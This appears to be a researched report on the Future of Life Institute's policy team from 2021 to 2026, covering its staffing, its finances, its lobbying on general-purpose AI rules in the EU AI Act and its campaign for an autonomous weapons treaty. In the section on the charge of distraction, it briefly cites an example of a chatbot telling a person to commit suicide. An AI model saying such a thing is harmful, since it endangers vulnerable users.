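# The Future of Life Institute's policy team under Mark Brakel, 2021 to 2026

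## How the team was built, from 2021

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced artificial intelligence. Five people founded it in March 2014: the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, who became its president; the physicist Anthony Aguirre, later its executive director; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. In its early years FLI mostly brought scientists together and published what they agreed on. At a conference in Puerto Rico in 2015 it circulated an open letter on AI safety, which Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed, and Musk gave $10 million for a research programme. A 2017 conference at Asilomar in California led to the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of rules for responsible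 AI development signed by prominent researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

FLI also campaigned against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film about these weapons, and in 2018 it drafted a letter calling for laws against them. FLI was very small. It spent $468,809 in 2020 and reported no salaries, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of its US tax filings. A $176,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, a large US grant-maker, equalled more than a third of FLI's income that year.

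### The first hires

FLI advertised three full-time policy posts in the spring of 2021 (Gilgallon, 2021, *FLI March 2021 Newsletter*). A director of European policy would lead its work in Europe on autonomous weapons and AI. A policy advocate would lobby the US government, mainly at federal level and on near-term AI rules, and a policy researcher would write practical studies for policymakers. The newsletter went out on 7 April, shortly before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and some weeks before the gift that made FLI rich. So FLI planned its move into Europe before the gift, when it had about $2.4 million.

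Mark Brakel took the European post in May 2021. He came from the Dutch diplomatic service, where he had served at the embassy in Iraq and worked on Middle East policy from The Hague. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, international relations at Johns Hopkins, and Arabic in Beirut, Damascus and Tunis. His earlier career had not involved computing. According to NEWS.am's summary of a November 2022 Politico article, he chose AI policy because he thought people could be effective in the field and too few worked in it.

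The second European hire, Risto Uuk, knew the subject better. He had done research for the European Commission on trustworthy AI, worked for the World Economic Forum on the economics of AI, and supported research on European AI policy at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a US charity. In a question-and-answer thread they opened on 31 January 2022, Brakel and Uuk said they were FLI's whole EU team and invited applications for a third member. In *FLI February 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) described the job as a full-time EU policy analyst in Brussels who would follow shifts in the city's politics and recommend how FLI should respond. By November 2022 the Brussels office, which had opened in mid-2021, had three staff. The third was probably Claudia Prettner, whom the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists as EU representative.

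Before Brakel took charge of all policy, he ran European policy and Jared Brown was director of US and international policy. According to CNAS's *Jared Brown*, a think tank's profile of him, Brown had been an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, and had worked on homeland security at the Department of Transportation.

Brakel's job titles suggest that he became director of policy between November 2022 and October 2023. He was director of European policy in January 2022, and Politico still used that title in November, though it may have been outdated by then. The 2022 annual report, published in October 2023, lists both him and Brown as "Director of Policy". The tax filing for 2022 also lists Brakel as director of policy, with Brown in his old post, but FLI would have prepared that form in 2023. A year later, ProPublica's list of key employees no longer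 includes Brown, and Landon Klein appears as director of US policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Mark Brakel* gives his current title as global director of policy.

In 2026, Uuk runs the Brussels work as head of European policy and research. He also sits on the Estonian government's AI advisory board, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risto Uuk*. Michael Kleinman is head of US policy in Washington. He came from Meta's AI policy team and had earlier been senior director of technology and human rights at Amnesty International USA, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Kleinman*. Jason Van Beek holds a separate post as chief government affairs officer.

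The Future of Life Institute's staff page also lists people who cover US state legislatures, national security, the security of computing hardware, the United Kingdom, the Middle East and multilateral talks. This brings the total to at least fifteen policy staff and advisers, including Brakel. They work mostly from Washington, California, Brussels, New York and Geneva.

### The money

In May 2021, the month Brakel started, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency valued at $665.8 million. The gift was in SHIB, a token that had begun as a joke and that others had sent him during that year's boom. He had expected FLI to be able to sell only a small part of it, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026), but FLI reportedly converted about $500 million of it to cash.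 FLI's 2021 tax filing roughly matches this account, showing $670.5 million in contributions and a $123.6 million loss on the sale of assets.

Very little of this stayed in FLI's own accounts. Its net assets fell from $537.1 million at the end of 2021 to $11.6 million a year later. During 2022, it granted $372.7 million to other charities and lost $150.8 million on its investments, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. The largest grant on record, $162.6 million, set up the Lightcone Foundation, a related grant-making body in Nevada. Another $25.0 million started the Future of Life Foundation, also a related body.

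Both amounts come from Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile in a database of funders, which dates them 2025. That date must be wrong for the grant to Lightcone, because FLI's grants in all of 2025 came to $26.7 million, while Lightcone's 2022 filing, which the charity database Siviq reproduces, shows revenue of $163.3 million. The smaller grant very probably dates from 2022 too, because the profile otherwise matches FLI's accounts for 2024 and earlier, and 2022 is the only year up to then in which FLI gave away that much.

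The two grants make up about half of what FLI gave away in 2022. Its financial statement lists only a total for the other $185 million or so, without recipients. FLI presented a selection of five grants in its annual report for that year, the largest of which was $1.1 million.

In 2025 Lightcone in turn gave FLI $45.2 million, and a single donor supplied 99% of FLI's revenue that year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*. FLI's executive director, Aguirre, sits on Lightcone's board. So Buterin's gift still works as a kind of endowment, but largely from outside FLI. FLI's own reserves at the end of 2025 would have covered about five weeks of that year's spending.

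The table gives the main figures in millions of dollars. Figures up to 2022 come from the tax filings, those for 2023 and 2024 from the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*, and those for 2025 from the latest audit. They cover all of FLI, including its grants, research fellowships and media work. Before 2023, the pay figures include only salaries.

| Year | Contributions received | Total spending | Pay | Net assets at year end |
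|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 670.5 | 16.1 | 0.2 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 379.0 | 2.1 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

The policy team's share of FLI's spending was modest at first. According to its annual report, FLI spent $4.4 million on its own activities in 2022, of which 10% (roughly $440,000) went to staff for EU advocacy and 5% (roughly $220,000) to staff for US advocacy. The larger share for Europe fits FLI's view at the time that the AI Act was its main opportunity.

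Such dependence on one fortune raises the question of who sets the policy. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) states in *Finances* that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and that it takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Tallinn, who has also donated, votes as one of five directors. These are FLI's own assurances, but the one about Buterin is easy to believe because he has publicly distanced himself from its recent lobbying.

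### What professional lobbying meant

FLI's leaders wrote in the 2022 annual report that in 2021 the institute began to change from a "small and largely volunteer-run organization" into an international one with staff and programmes. For policy work, this first meant hiring people who knew from the inside how governments handle an issue. A diplomat and a former congressional analyst each led half of the team, and the third member was a researcher who had worked for the European Commission. The founders stayed involved. Tegmark testified on general-purpose AI at the European Parliament in 2022 and addressed a US Senate forum in October 2023. The small team benefited from having a well-known scientist who could speak to legislators, and FLI has kept that division of labour.

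By February 2022 FLI also had an entry in the EU Transparency Register, the public database where organisations that lobby EU institutions declare their staff, spending and aims. It had joined the German parliament's lobby register on 31 January 2022, the same day that Brakel and Uuk started their thread. In the United States, its registered lobbying mainly concerned spending and research bills, including the United States Innovation and Competition Act of 2021, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute*.

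The Bundestag's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024) records that in June 2024 FLI declared one aim for the AI Act, which was to regulate general-purpose AI models. By June 2026, the only legislative aim listed in its German entry was a treaty on autonomy in weapons. FLI wanted Germany to start negotiations on a text that would ban weapons outside meaningful human control and set limits on the rest.

Spending figures in such registers can understate lobbying. In the Bundestag's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), FLI names three people who lobby in Berlin: Brakel, Tegmark and Anna Hehir, who works on autonomous weapons. Yet it declares zero euros and 0.00 full-time posts for 2025. The three probably visit only now and then (the entry mentions occasional events and direct meetings), and FLI probably counts their time as too little to report. An estimate of FLI's influence based on declared spending would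 therefore leave out its lobbying in Berlin.

The new staff also drafted changes to particular clauses, whereas in its earlier letters FLI had asked governments for broad measures, such as laws against a class of weapon. The Commission's draft of the AI Act banned manipulative AI only where it used "subliminal" techniques. In a newspaper column in early 2022, Uuk argued that most manipulation by AI would not be subliminal, since people would consciously perceive it. He asked for a wider definition of manipulation and for the ban to cover harm to society, such as damage to the democratic process. By November, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead members on the file, was pushing for a more comprehensive ban. Amnesty International and the digital rights network EDRi had joined Uuk in calling for changes, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to FLI.

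FLI used the same method outside the EU. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it published recommendations that included a draft declaration for the governments to adopt, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2025).

A good part of the European work took place in national capitals. EU governments negotiate laws in the Council, where the country holding the six-month presidency chairs the talks and drafts the compromise texts. A small lobby group can therefore have more influence through a few officials in the right ministry than through a large campaign in Brussels. In January 2022 Brakel and Uuk reported contacts with Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands, France and a few other countries. One priority they named was work in France, which then held the presidency, and in Czechia and Sweden, which would hold it next. They also admitted that two people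 could not cover many member states, which was one reason for the third hire.

Kai Zenner, who advised the centre-right member of the European Parliament Axel Voss on the AI Act, told Politico that FLI's staff were "rather pragmatic" and had "legal and technical expertise", but were sometimes too worried about technology. Others in Brussels feared that FLI drew attention to unlikely dangers and away from pressing ones. According to NEWS.am's summary, Politico also saw two liabilities in FLI's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many wealthy backers in technology, and its association with Musk, who was then laying off much of Twitter's staff. By that time, Musk's $10 million was much smaller than Buterin's gift. FLI now lists Musk's company SpaceXAI among those whose money it will not take.

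## General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems according to their intended use. Software for screening job applicants would face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. This approach suits a product with one use, but general-purpose AI (GPAI) has no single intended use. Companies can build the same large model into chatbots, tutoring software and hiring tools, and any flaw in the model carries over to all of them. Under the proposal, the model's developer could have had no obligations. Uuk (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that FLI and others warned of this gap in the public consultation of August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

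FLI wanted both the developer of a model and the company that applies it to have duties. A company that rents access to a model usually cannot inspect the training data or change the design, so it could not meet rules on data quality or accuracy. The developers were also few, rich and mostly American or Chinese, while many of their customers were small European firms. FLI still wanted those customers to be responsible for what they controlled, such as human oversight of a particular product.

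### The first drafts

FLI's first full response, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), came out on 4 August, three months after Brakel started. Eryk (2021), in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, illustrated one of the paper's ten recommendations with software for schools. The Commission's draft would cover an AI that assesses students, but not the same AI when it recommends biased teaching materials. FLI therefore wanted a risk assessment to cover all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses. According to excerpts in the reading notes *Brakel2021FLIPosition*, Brakel expected future systems to be even more general than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Less realistically, FLI wanted the planned European AI Board to be able to change the law "on its own and without restrictions", according to another reader's summary, *Literature note on Future of Life*.

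The August paper also asked for a ban on manipulative AI that covered more than "subliminal" techniques. Uuk then argued for this change in his newspaper column and in the Future of Life Institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022). By March, FLI had proposed exact wording in its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022). FLI accepted a suggestion by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), to limit the ban to "significant" cases. But it opposed his phrase "with the objective to", because companies rarely deploy an algorithm to do harm. Facebook's recommendations, for example, accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups on the site, according to internal research from 2018.

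FLI got roughly half of this. The final Article 5 covers purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and it applies whether distorting behaviour is the objective or only the effect. It protects individuals and groups but does not mention society at large. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, warned during the negotiations that key terms lacked precise definitions, which makes a wider ban harder to enforce.

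GPAI first entered the law as an exemption. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) records that Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, proposed an Article 52a under which selling such a system would not by itself trigger any duty. A company that put the system to a high-risk use would become its legal "provider" and carry all the duties. FLI wanted nearly the opposite. Uuk now describes the Slovenian draft as the earliest hint that GPAI needed its own treatment. That description is generous, and Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* treated the draft simply as an exclusion.

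In its March 2022 paper FLI drafted a replacement, and it repeated the same articles two months later in the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022):

- **Article 3** defined GPAI as systems that perform generally applicable functions and have many intended and unintended purposes.
- **Article 4a** made developers meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". They also had to assess foreseeable misuse, give customers safety information, keep checking for new risks and register their systems in an EU database.
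- **Article 4b** required an outside inspector, which EU law calls a notified body, to assess each system before it went on sale.
- **Article 4c** made other companies providers too if, for example, they substantially modified a system or sold it under their own name.

France, which by then held the presidency, circulated its own Articles 4a to 4c on 13 May in the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022). It dropped the Slovenian exemption. In line with FLI's principle, if others might put a GPAI system to high-risk uses, its developer would have to manage risks, govern data, write technical documentation, meet the accuracy and security standards, and help companies further down the chain to comply. But France let developers assess themselves, and it exempted small and medium-sized firms and any developer who, in good faith, ruled out high-risk uses in the instructions.

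Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, reported this under the headline "France backs major FLI position". The two sets of articles share their numbering and define GPAI with nearly the same list of functions, from image recognition to translation. But the list comes from the Slovenian text of November 2021, which FLI's definition repeats almost word for word, and Voss had already suggested in a draft opinion that the Act cover GPAI. The similar wording is therefore weak evidence that FLI influenced France. The timing is better evidence, because FLI had asked for such duties since the previous summer and France adopted them six months before ChatGPT came out. FLI had also made work in France a priority.

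### ChatGPT and the other campaigners

In September 2022, ten European software associations asked the EU to leave GPAI out of the law, according to Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022). On 25 October, FLI and nine other groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), argued the opposite to MEPs in *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). They wanted developers to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, which went further than FLI's own draft. They also defined GPAI by its ability to do "a range of distinct tasks" and cited a paper that Uuk and FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, had co-written that month.

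The Council settled its position in December. According to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, the Council kept duties for GPAI developers but left the hard questions for the Commission to answer later. ChatGPT had come out only a week before the Council's decision, so it cannot be why the Council covered GPAI.

Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter in the Commission, blames ChatGPT's timing for "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". It also cites FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. By June the Parliament had settled on a milder position, which included specific duties for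 "foundation models", its term for models that others adapt to many tasks, and further transparency rules for those that generate content.

By then many others were making FLI's case. Researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and elsewhere published a brief against exempting GPAI from the Act, and more than 50 people and institutions joined them, according to AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on far-off AI risks, co-wrote the brief, so people could support these rules without sharing FLI's outlook. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* reports that the brief also recommended the Council's definition as a model.

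*FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) updated FLI's requests for the trilogue, the closed talks on the final text. FLI asked for one broad definition of general-purpose AI, outside assessment before release, an end to the opt-out for developers who rule out high-risk uses, and a strong EU-level AI Office. It also made a new request for "know your customer" checks, which would have developers monitor how other companies used their models.

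They also opposed a separate category for foundation models. By their account, Anthropic sold Claude only as a finished product at the time, so Claude would have escaped the rules that applied to GPT-4. To avoid the extra duties, developers might also have stopped European firms from building on their models.

### The revolt of November 2023

In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They preferred "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Business and Human Rights Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* reports that they wanted no sanctions to apply at first. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* (2023) pointed out that together they could form a blocking minority in the Council.

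France and Germany each had a young company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, led Mistral's lobbying. Fortune (2023) quotes Tegmark telling him on X that former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old portfolios.

FLI responded with a campaign, which it presented in *Save the EU AI Act*. It published a comparison of the competing proposals and promoted a poll in which over 80% of Europeans surveyed wanted regulation. Uuk and FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn wrote that a law without rules for foundation models would hurt start-ups, because liability would shift from developers to the smaller firms using their models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, also opposed the three governments. AI experts sent their own letter to the German government on 28 November, according to Verfassungsblog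 (2023).

Negotiators agreed on binding rules in December. The Parliament probably did more to secure them than any campaign, since no law could pass without it and its negotiators had walked out over the issue. Voss was among those who rejected the three countries' proposal. FLI's success in Paris proved fragile. France led the opposition to duties for GPAI developers eighteen months after proposing them, once it had a developer of its own.

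### FLI's requests beside the final law

The final law divides general-purpose AI models into two tiers. All developers must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers have only the last two duties. For models with systemic risk, developers must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The law presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

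| FLI's request | The final law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One broad definition that includes foundation models | Article 3 defines a GPAI model by its generality and its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" | Largely met |
| Duties for both the developer and the company that applies the model | Articles 53 and 55 bind developers whatever the final use; under Article 25 a company that turns a system to a high-risk use becomes its provider | Met in principle, with lighter duties than FLI wanted and no customer checks |
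| A notified body assesses each GPAI system before sale | Developers of systemic-risk models run their own evaluations; the AI Office can test models itself | Not met |
| An independent EU agency that brings civil society into its talks with developers | The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises developers; a panel of independent experts advises it | Partly met |

Of the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI, the definition comes closest to showing FLI's direct influence. Brakel and Uuk had called the word "distinct" crucial, and the phrase "distinct tasks" appears in both the October 2022 letter and the final Article 3. FLI had less influence on the AI Office, which the Parliament had proposed before the July 2023 paper endorsed it. The Council of the EU presidency later wanted the office to oversee GPAI models centrally.

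FLI's clearest defeat was on outside assessment, an issue on which industry had lobbied hard. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft had asked EU governments to remove references to independent experts, while the US government suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

*Technology neutrality as a way to future proof regulation* found that the specific provisions on general-purpose AI significantly improved the Act's scope and made the law more durable.

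### How much influence FLI had

Politico's November 2022 profile is the best outside evidence of FLI's influence on the Act. According to NEWS.am's summary, it credited the group with influencing some of the Act's most controversial elements and placed Google and Microsoft on the losing side. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, praised the staff's expertise and said that "they raise a lot of good points". But Voss, the MEP he worked for, had himself proposed that the Act cover GPAI. The profile also appeared before the Parliament took its position and before the final talks, so its assessment applies better to the French draft than to the finished law.

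FLI faced far larger lobbies. It spent roughly $440,000 on EU advocacy staff in 2022, while Corporate Europe Observatory put the technology sector's EU lobbying budgets at €113 million, up 16% in two years. The industry figure covers every EU law, so the gap on AI alone was smaller. Corporate Europe Observatory's meeting counts are a better guide. MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, up to mid-October. Two-thirds were with industry and about a tenth with civil society. Senior Commission officials held 97, including 84 with industry and twelve with civil society. Google alone had ten. Meta also sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles, an effort that FLI's team of three could hardly match.

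Industry gained a good deal from this effort. Outside assessment was dropped, and the Parliament abandoned the idea of treating all GPAI as high-risk. But GPAI stayed in the law, although the software associations had asked in 2022 for it to be left out. FLI can reasonably claim part of the credit for that because it raised the problem early and offered usable text when few others were paying attention. It can claim less credit for the period after ChatGPT's release, when governments and the Parliament had their own reasons to act.

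### The charge of distraction

Brakel responded in Politico to the fear in Brussels that FLI distracted from present harms. He cited plane crashes in which no one could overrule the autopilot, and the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on an algorithm that maximised engagement. "These are AI safety failures today," he said, adding that more powerful systems might do more harm.

FLI's early papers support him. Their examples include anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, leaks of personal data and a chatbot that told a person to commit suicide. Digital rights groups also signed the October letter alongside FLI. The emphasis had shifted somewhat by July 2023, when Brakel and Uuk listed chemical, biological and cyber weapons beside discrimination and disinformation.

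The criticism continued with AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies fend off regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks, a new tactic that differs from how tobacco companies sowed doubt about the evidence against them. That argument fits FLI poorly, since FLI wanted binding rules that those companies opposed.

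Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reports that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, the movement to which Politico also tied FLI. He adds that a focus on catastrophe has growing influence there. The unit identifies the systemic risks of the most capable models, so its priorities could shape how developers have to comply.

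### From law to enforcement

FLI, a lobby group that helped to shape the AI Act, also publishes a widely read guide to the law. Its AI Act website began with an introduction by Uuk (2021), in *The AI Act*. The site now includes a searchable version of the Act and a tool companies can use to check their duties, according to FLI's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*. Its fortnightly newsletter has more than 40,000 subscribers.

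The Act left many details to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that tells GPAI developers how they can comply. Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting it, so any one group's influence is hard to identify. Alongside the Code, FLI's most visible contributions were feedback to the Commission in November 2024 on the panel of independent experts, and an introduction and summary on its website.

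Companies pressed for a weaker Code. Meyer (2025) reported that lawmakers behind the Act feared the EU was watering down its GPAI rules under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration. Meta's chief lobbyist threatened not to sign it without significant changes, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter calls for signatories to use independent evaluators, with exceptions. This voluntary provision partly meets FLI's earlier, unsuccessful request for outside checks. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

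In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the Act, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*. Talks first broke down over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, but negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the changes were in force by 29 July. They postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2028 for AI in regulated products.

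The deal left the GPAI rules intact and gave the AI Office stronger powers over some systems built on GPAI models, according to 1848's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. Enforcement of the GPAI chapter, which negotiators added to the 2021 proposal, therefore begins more than a year before the high-risk rules that were central to that proposal apply. Without the delay, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started to apply in the same month as GPAI enforcement.

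The Commission gained the power to enforce the GPAI duties on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office had more than 125 staff by July. Uuk wrote that month that the result would depend on whether officials were willing to make difficult decisions. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

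## Autonomous weapons and the United Nations

The AI Act does not cover military AI, so FLI has had to seek limits on autonomous weapons elsewhere, mostly at the United Nations. An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the outline of a tank or, in principle, a particular face. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained in a position published on 12 May 2021 that the user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

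### What FLI asks for

In *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Jones (2020) called a binding ban on all autonomous weapons the ideal outcome, but defined them narrowly as weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control". The definition excluded missile defence, because it does not target people, and the drones then in use, because as far as FLI knew they all kept a human in the loop.

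*Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which contains FLI's current wording, calls for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target humans, "are highly unpredictable" or "function beyond meaningful human control", and to regulate those that people can control. This is more selective than FLI's earlier wording, but the change is smaller than it looks because FLI now counts controllable systems as autonomous weapons too.

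The table compares this with the Red Cross position and the demands of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 civil society groups. The description of those demands comes from Human Rights Watch, one of the coalition's founders.

| Type of weapon | FLI | Red Cross, May 2021 | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | Ban | Ban if its effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" | No separate ban |
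| Targets people | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Lacks meaningful human control | Ban | No separate ban | Ban |
| All others | Limits on time and area of use | Limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations; human supervision, with the ability to step in and switch off | Rules to ensure meaningful human control |

FLI's position combines the Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons with the campaigners' test of human control. In practice the Red Cross would probably rule out uncontrolled weapons too, because it wants effective human supervision of every weapon that stays legal. The weak point of FLI's version is the word "meaningful". Jones admitted that its definition was still under discussion.

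The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) probably did more than FLI to shape what governments now consider. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Defense One (2021) that many states were likely to follow the ICRC's position. FLI quoted the ICRC's wording on unpredictable weapons within the month (Gilgallon, 2021, *FLI May 2021 Newsletter*). The ICRC repeated its call for binding rules in March 2026 (ICRC, 2026).

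### Why the forum matters

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on landmines, blinding lasers and other arms. The CCW works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. In March 2022 Russia refused to accept the agenda of a five-day meeting, ostensibly because sanctions prevented its delegates from travelling. Delegates spent two days on procedure and the other three in informal talks. The CCW agreed on eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons in 2019, but it has produced no new protocol on any weapon since 2003, according to *Key Forums Shaping the Global Debate on Autonomous Weapons* (2025), on FLI's weapons website.

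The UN General Assembly includes all 193 member states and decides by vote. It started the talks that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Willing states can also negotiate without the UN, as they did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, compared how states reached these three treaties. It attributed their success to a shared aim, majority voting, clear deadlines and wide participation, and recommended the same approach for autonomous weapons. FLI promoted the report in its *FLI November 2022 Newsletter* (2022) under the heading "Bidding adieu to the CCW?". In June, Stop Killer Robots (2022) had made a similar case for leaving the CCW. FLI already had doubts in 2020, when Jones expected "incremental progress at best" from the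 CCW.

The disadvantage of leaving is that the main military powers may not follow. In the Future of Life Institute's *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit*, a November 2023 interview, Brakel welcomed China's presence alongside the United States and warned against having two or three separate processes for AI rules. A weapons treaty negotiated without Washington and Moscow would create such a separate process. But he also wanted policymakers to go much further than the least that all countries would accept, which consensus rules rarely allow.

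### The team's work

In early 2021, shortly before Brakel joined, Emilia Javorsky and Anna Yelizarova relaunched FLI's website autonomousweapons.org as an introduction for the public, as Gilgallon reported. That autumn Javorsky and Brakel went to Geneva for a session of the CCW's expert group. Their main message, according to the *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021), was that technologists clearly agreed in opposing autonomous weapons that target humans. FLI could point to the 4,500 AI and robotics researchers who had called for a ban, but because these researchers chose to sign, their number does not show what the whole field thought.

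FLI also attended the CCW's review conference in December 2021, according to FLI's *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022* (2022). Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a binding protocol there. The conference told the expert group only to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

Supporters of a treaty then did more of their work outside the CCW. In a joint statement at the General Assembly in October 2022, seventy states called for binding rules. On 23 and 24 February 2023, Costa Rica held the first regional conference on autonomous weapons, where more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the Belén Communiqué, which calls for urgent negotiations on a treaty. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* describes the meeting as valuable for normalizing work outside the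 CCW and for including Caribbean states that do not belong to the convention.

FLI can claim little credit for the Costa Rica conference. The country's government organised it with FUNPADEM, a non-governmental organisation, according to the International Human Rights Clinic's *Stop Killer Robots Global Meeting Showcases Campaign’s Strength*. Stop Killer Robots had a strong presence, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued for a treaty and cited the research on forums, according to the International Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. The president of the Red Cross also addressed the meeting. The Future of Life Institute (2023) led its newsletter with the communiqué, but this does not show that its staff took part.

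In November 2023 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. A second resolution followed in 2024, with 161 votes in favour, 3 against and 13 abstentions. These figures are probably also from the committee vote.

These majorities overstate support for a treaty. The first resolution asked for views on how to address the problem and did not start negotiations. The Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) lists ten states that opposed a treaty, and only two of them, India and Russia, voted against the resolution. FLI counted 119 states in favour of a treaty, including China, which supports negotiations on "fully autonomous" weapons "if and when conditions are ripe".

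Brakel has also briefed the UN expert group and the defence committee of the German Bundestag, according to his AIDAQ speaker biography, which gives no dates. By 2024 Anna Hehir led FLI's work on autonomous weapons. That April she argued in an Axios podcast, *Anna Hehir* (2024), that there was a unique opportunity for a treaty banning the most dangerous of these weapons. Javorsky spoke on a panel at Austria's conference in Vienna the same month.

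The guide, published in August, was for diplomats new to the subject. It explains the forums, summarises governments' positions and answers common objections. It misdates the failed review conference by a year. FLI also keeps a public database of autonomous weapons and their manufacturers, and publishes a monthly newsletter. A small foreign ministry with no specialist could use all three, much as small firms use FLI's website on the AI Act.

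Meanwhile, the CCW became a more promising forum. In 2023 its members told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and the Dutch chair developed a draft that the group revised at each session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries supported that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

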